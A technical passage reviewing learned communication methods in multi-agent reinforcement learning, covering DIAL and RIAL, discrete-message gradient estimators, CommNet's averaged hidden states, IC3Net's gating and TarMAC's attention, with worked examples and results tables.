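Foerster and colleagues use a simplified game to explain why RIAL struggles. A sender sees a random bit *s*₁, a receiver sees a random bit *s*₂ and chooses a bit *a*, and the reward is (−1)^(*s*₁+*s*₂+*a*). Until the receiver uses the message, rewards of 1 and −1 are equally common whatever the sender transmits. The sender's average error is therefore zero, and its estimates do not change on average. DIAL multiplies each reward by the receiver's sensitivity to the message, which varies with *s*₂ and *a*. The products do not generally cancel, so the sender gets a usable learning signal from the same runs.

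These were small games with two to four agents, and RIAL has done better since. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, simulated a task very similar to the scout's. An aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there. With two bits per decision, RIAL succeeded on 99.8% of runs, and DIAL with its original noisy unit succeeded on 99.1%. But *CtD* (2026) leaves messages trained by reinforcement learning out of its comparison because earlier work found them inferior in referential games, where a receiver must pick out the item a sender describes.

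### Why DIAL adds noise

A real number can carry far more than one bit. Without noise, the scout could use a single output to send 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 for the four sectors, and the driver could learn to tell them apart, so the team would succeed every time in training. After training, the threshold would turn the lower two values into 0 and the upper two into 1, and the success rate would drop to 1/2 at best.

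Noise makes such codes unreliable during training. With σ = 2, an *m* of 0 typically comes out anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88, whereas an *m* of 6 typically stays above 0.98. The sender therefore does best with large positive or negative values, which keep their meaning after thresholding. In the switch riddle, messages bunched around the middle of the range when trained without noise, but formed two groups when trained with it. Foerster and colleagues estimate that above σ = 2 the channel reliably carries only one bit.

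The amount of noise needed depends on how much the agents would gain by encoding more than one bit in each real number. Foerster and colleagues kept σ at 0.5 and varied the length of the digit-naming game. When four bits could arrive, replacing the real numbers with bits did not reduce performance. When only one could arrive, performance fell to about 70% of its training level, because the agents had encoded extra information about the ten digits in one number.

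### Other ways to train discrete messages

A threshold's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the chain rule passes back no gradient. DIAL's noisy unit is one solution. Methods that treat messages as actions avoid the problem because they need only the reward and the probability of the message sent. REINFORCE, the classic version, gives gradients that are correct on average, but *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) points out that they are very noisy, and more so the more dimensions a message has. The alternatives reduce the noise but introduce some systematic error.

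Straight-through estimation sends a real bit during training but calculates the gradient as if the threshold had passed its input through unchanged. The receiver learns from real bits from the start, but the sender's gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose the receiver's error is (*b* − 0.4)² when it gets bit *b*, and the sender transmits 1 with probability *p*. The error is 0.16 for a 0 and 0.36 for a 1, so the sender should always transmit 0. The correct gradient of the average error with respect to *p* is the difference, 0.20. Straight-through estimation instead uses the slope of the error at the bit actually sent, which is −0.8 at 0 and 1.2 at 1. The average of this slope is 2*p* − 0.8. If *p* starts at 0.2, the average is −0.4, so training raises *p* until it settles at 0.4, when it should fall to 0.

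Wang and Bui (2026) explain in *Beyond ReinMax* that, in general, the straight-through method replaces the difference between two losses with a first-order approximation. A newer estimator, ReinMax, in effect averages the slopes at both ends. In the example, this gives the exact answer, (−0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 0.20. However, ReinMax's gradients are noisier. When Wang and Bui trained a model of images, the gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4 with ReinMax and 2.7 with straight-through estimation. They developed two variants of ReinMax to reduce the noise, but their experiments did not involve communicating agents.

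Gumbel-Softmax handles messages with more than two values. To draw message *i* with probability πᵢ, a program can add a random number *g*ᵢ from the Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and take the largest. Gumbel-Softmax replaces "take the largest" with a smooth formula:

*y*ᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ).

Gumbel-Softmax produces a blend of all the messages. A low temperature τ puts almost all the weight on one message but makes the gradients noisy. Raising τ steadies the gradients, but the receiver then trains on blends it will never receive in use. Jang and colleagues start with a high τ and lower it gradually. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021), the gradient is unbiased for blended messages but biased for discrete ones. A straight-through version sends only the message with the largest weight and uses the blend to compute the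 gradient. Wang and colleagues replaced DIAL's noisy unit with Gumbel-Softmax in the Implicit Channel Protocol because their messages had more than two values.

Vector quantisation gives sender and receiver a shared codebook of *K* vectors. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), a network turns what the sender observes into a vector, rounds it to the nearest vector in the codebook and sends that codebook vector's number, which takes log₂ *K* bits. The receiver uses the number to look up the vector. During training, the gradient passes straight through the rounding step, and extra loss terms pull the sender's output and the chosen codebook vector towards each other. With 16 vectors, a message takes four bits, and Farooq and Iqbal estimate that rounding preserved about 85–95% of the information in the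 sender's output.

The usual failure is a collapsed codebook. A codebook vector moves only when it is the nearest one, so vectors that start too far away may never be used. At worst, the sender transmits the same number whatever it observes. Collapse can be temporary. Chauhan and Bera's senders used a single code for roughly the first two million training steps, but the success rate of a channel that looked like a failure rose from 0.38 to 0.98 by 13 million steps. A designer who stops such a run early may reject a channel that would have worked.

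### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Most of these methods were first tested on different tasks with different learners. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) compared four of them within DIAL and added a hybrid, ST-DRU. They ran each method five times per task. ST-DRU applies DIAL's noise and then sends a 0 or 1, but takes its gradient from DIAL's smooth formula.

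In the matching game, each agent receives a number, broadcasts one message, and says whether everyone received the same number. The score is how many agents answer correctly, and guessing gets half of them right. One version flips a random bit of a three-bit message half the time. In Speaker–Listener, scores closer to zero are better. COMA-DIAL combines DIAL's message gradients with a stronger method for learning actions.

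| Task | Maximum | Straight-through | DIAL's noisy unit | ST-DRU | Gumbel-Softmax | Straight-through Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 3 agents, 4 numbers | 3 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.69 | 2.91 |
| Matching, 5 agents, 256 numbers | 5 | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.76 |
| Matching, 10 agents, 2 numbers, bit errors | 10 | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 9.84 |
| Speaker–Listener, DIAL | – | −32.2 | −22.3 | −30.0 | −21.5 | −24.2 |
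| Speaker–Listener, COMA-DIAL | – | −23.5 | −13.1 | −13.3 | −14.1 | −15.2 |

Straight-through estimation worked best when the channel was reliable and the code was simple. With 256 numbers, it came close to the maximum after about 5,000 training iterations, while the other methods began to improve only after 15,000. The noise in those methods hides the message until the sender's outputs have grown large enough.

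With bit errors, the straight-through method did little better than guessing. One bit is normally enough to distinguish two numbers, but correcting a flipped bit takes a three-bit code, such as 000 for one number and 111 for the other. The straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that the noise in the other methods helps senders explore different codes.

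Both Gumbel methods lost a little performance in several tasks because they still sampled messages at random after training. Sending the most probable message instead would remove that source of error.

Vanneste and colleagues recommend ST-DRU as the only method that never failed. They also cite a task with several listeners, where only ST-DRU and Gumbel-Softmax did well. Their recommendation seems too generous. Under ordinary DIAL, ST-DRU scored −30.0 in Speaker–Listener, close to the worst score. In a harder task from Chauhan and Bera, where two robot arms carry a bar, ST-DRU succeeded on 48.6% of runs, no better than the 49.4% reached without messages, while RIAL succeeded on 69.1%. No method is a safe default, so it makes sense to try at least two before concluding that a channel has no value.

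### Learning how precise a message should be

Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, use a discrete channel that allows unbiased gradients. The sender and receiver generate the same random noise. The sender adds it to a real number, rounds the sum to the nearest integer, and sends that integer. The receiver then subtracts the noise. Suppose the sender wants to convey 2.3 and the shared noise is 0.4. The sum, 2.7, rounds to 3, and the receiver gets 2.6. With noise of −0.4, the sum is 1.9, which rounds to 2, and the receiver gets 2.4.

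The error is random and independent of the number sent, so the process is equivalent to adding noise to a continuous message. A change in the sender's number changes the recovered number by the same amount, so the chain rule applies exactly. The agents use the same channel during and after training, which avoids the mismatch that DIAL needs noise to prevent.

Larger integers take more bits, so a penalty on message length encourages the sender to use fewer bits. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on a grid of 64 squares, where a speaker tells a listener which square is the goal. The two agents always succeeded. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, which came up in 51.5% of runs, and 15.98 bits for the rarest, which came up in 0.3%.

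The learned code was still inefficient. Its reported average of 4.75 bits was below the six bits needed to name any of 64 squares, but only six squares were ever goals, and three bits are enough to name any of those. The theoretical minimum average is 1.81 bits. Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the excess to the speaker seeing the rarest goal in only 52 episodes, compared with over 25,000 for the most common goal.

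Kapoor and colleagues also added the method to four existing communication architectures. It usually gave a better balance of success and bandwidth than fixed rounding with straight-through gradients, but many of the results from five seeds had wide margins of error. The method also fails if the agents' random numbers are not synchronised, and the researchers have not tested how much desynchronisation it can tolerate.

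### Discrete or continuous messages

If the link has enough capacity, the designer can avoid the problem by keeping messages continuous, as CommNet does when it passes gradients across agents. A message of 64 numbers at 32 bits each takes 2,048 bits, a thousand times what the scout needs.

Discrete messages seem to reduce performance only slightly. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that teams succeeded on 70–74% of tasks whether their messages were discrete or continuous. With discrete messages, decision trees built to imitate the agents matched their choices 11.6 to 13.2 percentage points more often than with continuous messages, and verification ran three to four times faster. Part of this advantage comes from the verification software, which accepts only a finite number of states, so the researchers had to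 sort the continuous messages into clusters first.

Training may also be more stable with discrete messages. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports similar accuracy for discrete and continuous messages on a comparison task, but 5 of 20 training runs with continuous messages collapsed, while none of the 20 with discrete messages did.

### When gradients cannot pass between agents

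Every method that sends gradients through the channel needs a trainer with access to both the sender's and the receiver's networks. Two companies whose vehicles meet at a junction may refuse to share their networks, and a receiver may be a person or a hand-written program, which has no gradient to pass back. Robots that keep learning on real hardware would have to return a real-valued correction for every bit they received, over the same limited-capacity link.

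When a central trainer is available but the receiver's network is not suitable for training the sender, the sender can learn from a critic, a separate network that estimates the team's return from all agents' data. Vanneste and colleagues cite MADDPG, a widely used algorithm that trains messages this way. Without a central trainer, the sender learns only from the reward, as in RIAL.

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) tested how well that works when agents share neither parameters nor gradients. In one game, each of two agents saw a photograph from one of ten classes and had to name the class of its partner's photograph. Agents trained as in RIAL scored 0.099 out of 1, compared with 0.082 for agents without a channel, so their messages barely improved their scores.

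Lin and colleagues instead train each sender without reward. The sender learns to compress its observation into a short discrete message from which it can reconstruct the observation, and only the receiver learns from reward. The messages are informative even before the receiver understands them, so training no longer stalls with an uninformative sender and a receiver that ignores it. The score in the photograph game rose to 0.348. In a second game, where two agents had to open a red door before a blue one, the score was 0.984, against 0.174 for the RIAL-like agents. Training the sender on reward as well made the results worse in both games.

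These messages are not emergent in the sense used here, because they were shaped by a reconstruction goal instead of the task. They also describe whatever the sender sees, whether or not it is needed. A scout trained this way might use its two bits to describe the colour of the sky and leave out the sector.

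## CommNet: sharing averaged hidden states

CommNet, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps its messages continuous after training, so it needs no noisy unit like DIAL's. Each agent transmits its hidden state, the vector of numbers inside its network, rather than producing a separate message. Each receiver gets the average of the other agents' vectors.

### From observation to action

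CommNet treats the whole team as one large network that turns all the agents' observations into all their actions. Every agent runs a copy of the same modules. In a team of *J* agents, agent *j* chooses its action as follows:

1. An encoder *r* turns the observation *s*ⱼ into a hidden vector, *h*ⱼ⁰ = *r*(*s*ⱼ). The communication vector *c*ⱼ⁰ starts at zero.
2. A module *f*ⁱ combines the two vectors into a new hidden vector: *h*ⱼⁱ⁺¹ = *f*ⁱ(*h*ⱼⁱ, *c*ⱼⁱ).
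3. The agent receives the mean of the others' new vectors: *c*ⱼⁱ⁺¹ = (1/(*J* − 1)) Σ *h*ₖⁱ⁺¹, where the sum runs over every agent *k* except *j*.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has the vector *h*ⱼᴷ, where *K* is the chosen number of communication steps.
5. A decoder *q* turns *h*ⱼᴷ into a probability for each action, and the agent draws one.

Since *c*ⱼ⁰ is zero, the first module has only the agent's own observation to work with. Information from teammates enters at the second module.

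In the simplest case, a module multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix *H* and the communication vector by a matrix *C*, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. Stacking all the agents' vectors into one long vector **h** gives **h**ⁱ⁺¹ = σ(*T*ⁱ**h**ⁱ), where *T* has this block form, with *B* = *C*/(*J* − 1):

```
    | H  B  B  …  B |
    | B  H  B  …  B |
T = | B  B  H  …  B |
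    | ⋮  ⋮  ⋮  ⋱  ⋮ |
    | B  B  B  …  H |
```

The diagonal blocks carry each agent's own state forward, and the other blocks carry messages. *T* has only two distinct blocks, so it can grow or shrink as agents join or leave without any new parameters. Ten agents with 50-number vectors need 5,000 weights per layer, whereas an unrestricted matrix of the same size would need 250,000. The order of the agents doesn't matter, and dividing by *J* − 1 keeps the incoming vector on the same scale in teams of different sizes.

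Sukhbaatar and colleagues also describe three variants. With local connectivity, an agent averages only the vectors of agents within a certain range. Skip connections feed the encoded observation *h*ⱼ⁰ into every later module, so that the agent still has it after several rounds of communication. The recurrent variant replaces communication steps with time steps. It applies one module and draws an action at every time step, so each agent uses the average of its teammates' hidden states from the previous step.

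### What an average loses

Suppose three agents have the hidden vectors *h*₁ = (2, 0), *h*₂ = (0, 4) and *h*₃ = (4, 2). They receive

*c*₁ = (2, 3),  *c*₂ = (3, 1),  *c*₃ = (1, 2).

Let *H* copy an agent's own vector, *C* subtract the incoming vector, and σ replace negative numbers with zero. The new hidden vectors are (0, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 0). Each agent's new vector shows how far its old one exceeded its teammates' average, which the agent could not have computed alone.

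If the teammates' vectors were instead *h*₂ = (1, 5) and *h*₃ = (3, 1), agent 1 would still receive (2, 3) and behave exactly as before. The same would happen if agents 2 and 3 swapped their original vectors. If the vectors were map coordinates, agent 1 could not tell where its teammates were or which one was where.

An average also doesn't show how many agents contributed to it. One teammate at (2, 3) and five teammates at (2, 3) produce the same vector, and the difference could matter to a driver waiting to cross a road. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that when a network combines vectors from neighbouring nodes with a suitable encoding, a mean preserves the proportions of the different vectors in a group, and a sum preserves the exact number of each. A maximum preserves only which vectors are present. When vectors rarely repeat, the mean is as powerful as the sum.

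The proof assumes that the vectors come from a countable set. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) points out that the proof fails for continuous vectors, and combines the mean with the maximum, minimum and standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviations are (2, 1) for the first pair of teammates and (1, 2) for the second, so agent 1 could tell the pairs apart. It still couldn't detect whether two teammates had swapped vectors, unless the vectors identified their senders.

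Agents can also learn vectors whose averages stay distinct. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, studied a counting task in which each agent receives one of two labels, which change from run to run, and must say how many teammates have the same one. Three trained agents placed the eight possible labels along a curve, where nearly every pair had a different average. If the labels were evenly spaced on a line, labels 1 and 5 would have the same average as labels 2 and 4.

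One pair of cases still had nearly identical averages. Two teammates with label 0 produced (2.03, 1.91), while teammates with labels 6 and 7 produced (2.05, 1.86). An agent holding label 6 should answer "none" in the first case and "one" in the second.

### The lever game

Sukhbaatar and colleagues began with a task that requires little besides coordination. In each round, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 must each pull one of five levers. An agent sees its own identity number but not who else is playing. The reward is proportional to the number of different levers the team pulls.

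They trained CommNet in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the agents had only the reward. With supervision, the training program told each agent the correct lever, which it found by sorting the five identity numbers and matching each agent's place in the order to a lever. The silent team used the same network with the communication vector set to zero. The scores are the fraction of levers pulled, averaged over 500 test rounds:

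| Team | Reinforcement learning | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CommNet | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The trained silent team was a weak baseline, scoring lower than random choice would. If all five agents choose uniformly at random, the probability that none of them pulls a given lever is (4/5)⁵, so the expected score is 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67. Agents that never pulled one lever and chose uniformly among the other four would score about 0.61, so the silent agents probably favoured some levers over others.

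The best silent rule assigns 100 of the identity numbers to each lever and scores 0.674, hardly better than chance. Under reinforcement learning, communication added about 0.27 to this score, less than the 0.35 that the table suggests. The result is still strong, because no silent team can come near 0.94.

### The traffic junction

The best-known CommNet experiment is a simulated crossroads on a 14-by-14 grid. Cars arrive at random from four directions, with at most ten on the grid at once, and each follows one of three routes. At every step a car either advances one cell or brakes. A collision reduces the team's reward by 10, and each car also reduces it by 0.01 times the number of steps since it arrived, which discourages waiting. A run lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide. Each car sees the three-by-three block of cells around it and can communicate with every other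 car.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with a silent team and two other communicating teams. In the fully connected team, *T* could be any matrix. In the discrete team, agents sent symbols and learned them by reinforcement learning. Each team used three kinds of module: a feed-forward network, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that help it retain information for longer. The table gives the percentage of failed runs, with the standard deviation over five training runs:

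| Module | Silent | Fully connected | Discrete | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| Simple recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

CommNet had the lowest failure rate with every module. Its advantage over the silent team was 18.4 percentage points with the feed-forward network but only 7.8 with the LSTM, because the silent team did much better with an LSTM. The fully connected team's worse results reflect a training problem. Its unrestricted matrix could be set to match a CommNet layer, so with the best weights it would do at least as well as CommNet. But it had far more weights to learn, and with the simple recurrent network it failed more often than the silent team.

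The advantage of communication grew as Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced the cars' vision. Even when the cars could not see each other, CommNet succeeded on about 90% of runs.

Changing the roads had a larger effect. On an easy version, where two one-way roads cross on a seven-by-seven grid, the failure rate was 15.8% for the silent team, 1.1% for the discrete team and 0.3% for CommNet. The hard version has four connected junctions and up to 20 cars. The silent team failed 26.9% of the time there and CommNet 22.5%, both with standard deviations of about 6 points. Local connectivity lowered CommNet's rate to 21.1%. With five training runs per team, a difference this small is weak evidence that the messages helped.

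### What the cars sent

To see what the cars had learned to send, Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded each car's vector *Ch*, its contribution to the other cars' hidden states before averaging. Most of these vectors were close to zero, even where the hidden state *h* was not. The researchers suggest that this may be because the cars share a channel, where simultaneous messages would obscure one another. The averaging step supports this explanation. With nine teammates, each vector reaches the receiver at a ninth of its size and mixed with eight others. If those eight are near zero, the receiver can still use the ninth.

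The remaining vectors formed clusters. In simulations with only two cars, vectors from three of the clusters appeared consistently when one car was at a particular place or pair of places. They also coincided with the other car braking where it might otherwise have caused a collision. The team had also learned a fixed right of way that needed no messages, in which cars arriving from the left never gave way to the others.

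The near-zero vectors do not reduce traffic on the channel, because in CommNet's equations a car transmits its whole hidden state and the matrix *C* shrinks it afterwards. In these experiments the hidden state had 50 numbers, or 1,600 bits at 32 bits each.

### Combat and reading

In a third task, five agents fought five hand-written bots on a 15-by-15 grid. Each fighter could take three hits, and could attack only enemies in the three-by-three block around it. The bots had an advantage because they shared their vision: if one saw an agent, they all did. The table shows the percentage of battles won:

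| Team | Feed-forward | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 34.2 ± 1.3 | 37.3 ± 4.6 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
| Fully connected | 17.7 ± 7.1 | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 19.6 ± 4.2 |
| Discrete | 29.1 ± 6.7 | 33.4 ± 9.4 | 46.4 ± 0.7 |
| CommNet | 44.5 ± 13.4 | 44.4 ± 11.9 | 49.5 ± 12.6 |

CommNet again had the best averages, but its results varied so much between training runs that the 5-point gain with the LSTM could easily be chance. Widening each agent's view from three by three to five by five cells helped more than the channel did, raising the silent feed-forward team's win rate from 34.2% to 60.5%. Adding CommNet to the wider view raised it to 73.0%, and this time the results varied little between runs.

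Sukhbaatar and colleagues also applied CommNet to bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, by giving each sentence its own agent. This was supervised learning, with no environment to act in. Communication reduced the average error from 15.2% to 7.1%, but a network designed for reasoning over stories had an error of 4.2%.

### What the design assumes

CommNet's equations require all agents to exchange real-valued vectors in step. No agent can compute its average until every other agent has finished the previous module, so one late vector delays the whole team. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes the method as assuming that agents can share their internal states in real time. If every pair of agents has its own link, ten cars send 90 vectors per exchange and 20 cars send 380. Wittner identifies this growth as the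 main weakness of fully connected designs. A shared radio channel would need only one broadcast per car, if all the cars were within range.

A CommNet agent also acts on the same hidden state that it transmits. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that shortening the messages therefore shrinks the network that chooses the actions. When they reduced the messages from 64 numbers towards a single one, CommNet either scored low throughout or deteriorated quickly. Their own method keeps a larger vector for the policy and sends a separate, smaller one.

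The third assumption is a single reward for the whole team. This is part of the definition of a Dec-POMDP, but it can slow learning, because a car that drives well is penalised whenever two others collide. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, tested an alternative, IC3Net, which trains each agent on its own part of the reward and adds a gate that can block an agent's messages. In the traffic junction they kept the gate open, so the main difference from CommNet was the reward. When cars could not see one another, both methods succeeded on 93.0% of runs in the easy version. In the medium version, which is the original crossroads, IC3Net reached 89.3% and CommNet 54.3%. In the hard version the figures were 72.4% and 50.2%.

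Singh and colleagues also object that CommNet agents expose everything in their hidden states. This is a serious problem if the agents compete, but agents that share one reward gain nothing by hiding information from each other.

### Averaging in larger teams

As a team grows, each agent has less influence on the average. If one teammate's vector changes by some amount, the receiver's input changes by half that amount in a team of three and by only 1/23 of it in a team of 24. Attention is an obvious alternative, because it lets a receiver give some messages more weight than others. Vanneste and colleagues compared the two within CommNet on their counting task, using 16-number messages and five training runs per setting. The scores are the proportion of correct answers:

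| Agents | Possible labels | Silent | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Averaging did at least as well as attention in every setting, which surprised Vanneste and colleagues. It still worked with 24 labels, even though a message held only 16 numbers. Its scores fell sharply as agents were added, but so did those of the other methods, partly because a larger team has more possible counts to choose from. In the larger teams, the scores for averaging and attention also differed by less than the variation between runs.

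The task suits averaging unusually well. An agent that knows the size of its team can calculate a count from a proportion, and every message is equally relevant, so attention has nothing to filter out. The scores for silent agents are too low here as well. With three agents and two equally likely labels, a silent agent that always answers "one" is right half the time. With 24 agents, always giving the most likely answer would score about 0.16, so averaging still beat silence there, but by less than the table shows.

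Results on StarCraft maps are mixed. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) compared averaging with attention in a system where agents pass vectors to their neighbours over one or more rounds. On 6h_vs_8z, a hard map with six agents, attention won more battles at every number of rounds tested. On two maps with ten agents, attention did better with one round, but averaging did about as well with five or more.

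Singh and colleagues tested how CommNet scales in a game where predators search a grid for stationary prey. With three predators on a five-by-five grid, CommNet took 9.1 steps on average, compared with 16.4 for a team that was trained on the same reward but couldn't communicate. With ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, CommNet took 76.5 steps and the other team took 77.4, so communication had almost no benefit. Because the grid grew along with the team, the experiment can't separate the effect of team size from that of grid size.

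In one StarCraft task, communication appeared to hurt performance. Ten units had to find an enemy on a large map, and CommNet succeeded in 9.2% of runs, compared with 18.0% for the silent team. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet agents tended to gather in one place before exploring, which wasted the advantage of having ten searchers. In a combat task, where staying together is a good strategy, CommNet won 88.0% of battles, compared with 51.8% for the silent team.

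### CommNet as a baseline

Researchers still use CommNet and its traffic task. *MUTE* (2026) uses the task's medium and hard junctions with cars that observe only themselves. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes CommNet among six baselines and says that averaging limits what the messages can express. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) compares CommNet with four later methods on the easy junction.

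CommNet's reported success rates on this task differ widely:

| Test | What a car sees | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Three-by-three block | 99.7% | 92.4–98.4% | 77.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | Only itself | 93.0% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| Canesse and colleagues | Only itself | 31.2% | 77.0% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | One cell in each direction | 74% | – | – |

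Vision explains only part of this. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported about 90% on the medium junction without vision, where Singh and colleagues later measured 54.3%. CommNet can clearly do better than the 31.2% that Canesse and colleagues reported on the easy version, which is lower than their own CommNet score on the medium version and close to the 30.2% that Singh and colleagues found for a silent team.

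Changes to training can also make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues measured the 74% success rate with one round of communication, and a second round improved it markedly. They also tried penalising messages whose magnitude is spread over many numbers instead of concentrated in a few. With one round, this penalty raised CommNet's success rate to 90%, though training took longer to converge. They call the penalised quantity "message entropy", but it doesn't measure how much information a message conveys, because a single real number can encode a lot.

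A low CommNet score is therefore poor evidence that averaging is at fault. Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026), in *IntNet*, tested several methods on simulated driving tasks with three or four learning vehicles. The table shows how often all of those vehicles reached their destinations:

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 62.6% | 65.3% | 10.3% |
| CommNet | 64.1% | 41.0% | 26.3% |
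| IntNet | 97.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |

IntNet also sends predictions of each vehicle's future actions, and it did far better on all three tasks. But at the intersection, CommNet did 24 points worse than the silent team, although a CommNet team can reproduce silent behaviour by setting *C* to zero. Training failed to find even that solution, so the intersection result is weak evidence of what averaged messages can achieve.

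## Choosing who sends, to whom and how much

CommNet agents send their whole hidden state to everyone at every step. Few real links can carry that much, and a receiver may do worse with twenty messages than with only the two it needs. A designer can restrict when agents send, which messages a receiver uses, who may use a shared channel, which agents are linked, and how much information each message carries. The best-known methods for the first four choices date from 2018 to 2024, and in all of them the sender supplies messages without being asked. HiComm, from 2026, lets the receiver request the messages.

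### When to send

IC3Net, Singh and colleagues' variant of CommNet, has a gate that controls when each agent sends. At every step, a small network reads agent *j*'s hidden state and draws *g*ⱼ, which is 1 to send and 0 to stay silent. Each receiver *i* then gets

*c*ᵢ = (1/(*J* − 1)) *C* Σ *g*ⱼ*h*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents and *J* is the size of the team. In the earlier example, agent 1 received (2, 3), the average of (0, 4) and (4, 2). If agent 3 closes its gate, agent 1 receives (0, 2). The divisor stays the same, so agent 1 can't distinguish a silent teammate from one whose vector is all zeros.

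A hard gate passes back no gradient, so Singh and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE. Individual rewards give agents with conflicting interests a reason to close their gates. To test this, the researchers had predators search a five-by-five grid for a stationary prey that could also transmit. A predator lost 0.05 per step until it reached the prey. It then earned 0.05 per step, multiplied by the number of predators at the prey in the cooperative version and divided by that number in the competitive version.

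The prey earned reward only until a predator arrived, and it learned to stay silent. Competing predators seldom transmitted, and when they did, it was mostly before they reached the prey. Cooperating predators kept their communication gates open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open for such teams, as they did in the traffic junction task.

Pynadath and Tambe's theorem on free messages predicts the cooperative result, because a team gains nothing by staying silent when sending messages doesn't reduce its reward. A gate in a Dec-POMDP is therefore likely to reduce traffic only if the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each message.

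Much of IC3Net's advantage comes from its individual rewards. With ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, a team without communication took 77.4 steps with a team reward and 75.0 with individual rewards. CommNet, which uses communication and a team reward, took 76.5. IC3Net, which combines communication with individual rewards, took 52.4. Neither communication nor individual rewards helped much alone, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the rewards because IC3Net also differs from CommNet in its gate.

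*When to Communicate* criticises the gate as a black box, because it learns from reward alone and has no explicit measure of uncertainty or of disagreement between agents. A simpler rule is easier to inspect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe temporal message control, a method from 2020 in which an agent broadcasts only if

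‖*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁‖ > δ or *t* − *t*_last > *w*.

The first condition holds when the message has changed by more than δ, and the second when the agent has been silent for more than *w* steps. Between transmissions, receivers keep using the last message they received.

### Whom to hear

A gate controls whether an agent sends, but every receiver still averages whatever arrives. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let each receiver weight the messages differently. A message has a signature *k*, which indicates what kind of agent it concerns, and a value *v*, which holds the content. Receiver *j* computes a query *q*ⱼ from its own hidden state and combines the values as follows:

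αⱼᵢ = exp(*q*ⱼ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σₙ exp(*q*ⱼ·*k*ₙ/√*d*),  *c*ⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Here *d* is the length of the signature, and the sums include the receiver's own message. Suppose the three agents from the CommNet example send their vectors as values, with signatures of four numbers, and agent 1's query is (2, 1, 0, 0):

| Sender | Signature | *q*·*k* | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
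| Agent 3 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 2) |
| Agent 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |
| Agent 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (2, 0) |

Agent 1 receives (2.84, 2.31), which is mostly agent 3's message. If agents 2 and 3 swapped values but kept their signatures, it would receive (1.16, 3.15). CommNet's average would be (2, 3) in both cases.

Attention should help most when agents need different information, and Das and colleagues found some support for this. Four agents searched a large image for coloured shapes. When all four had to find red, averaging and attention both succeeded in 89.5% of runs, compared with 83.6% without communication. When two had to find red, one green and one blue, the success rate was 69.1% without communication, 82.4% with averaging and 85.8% with attention. The difference between averaging and attention is about as large as its standard error.

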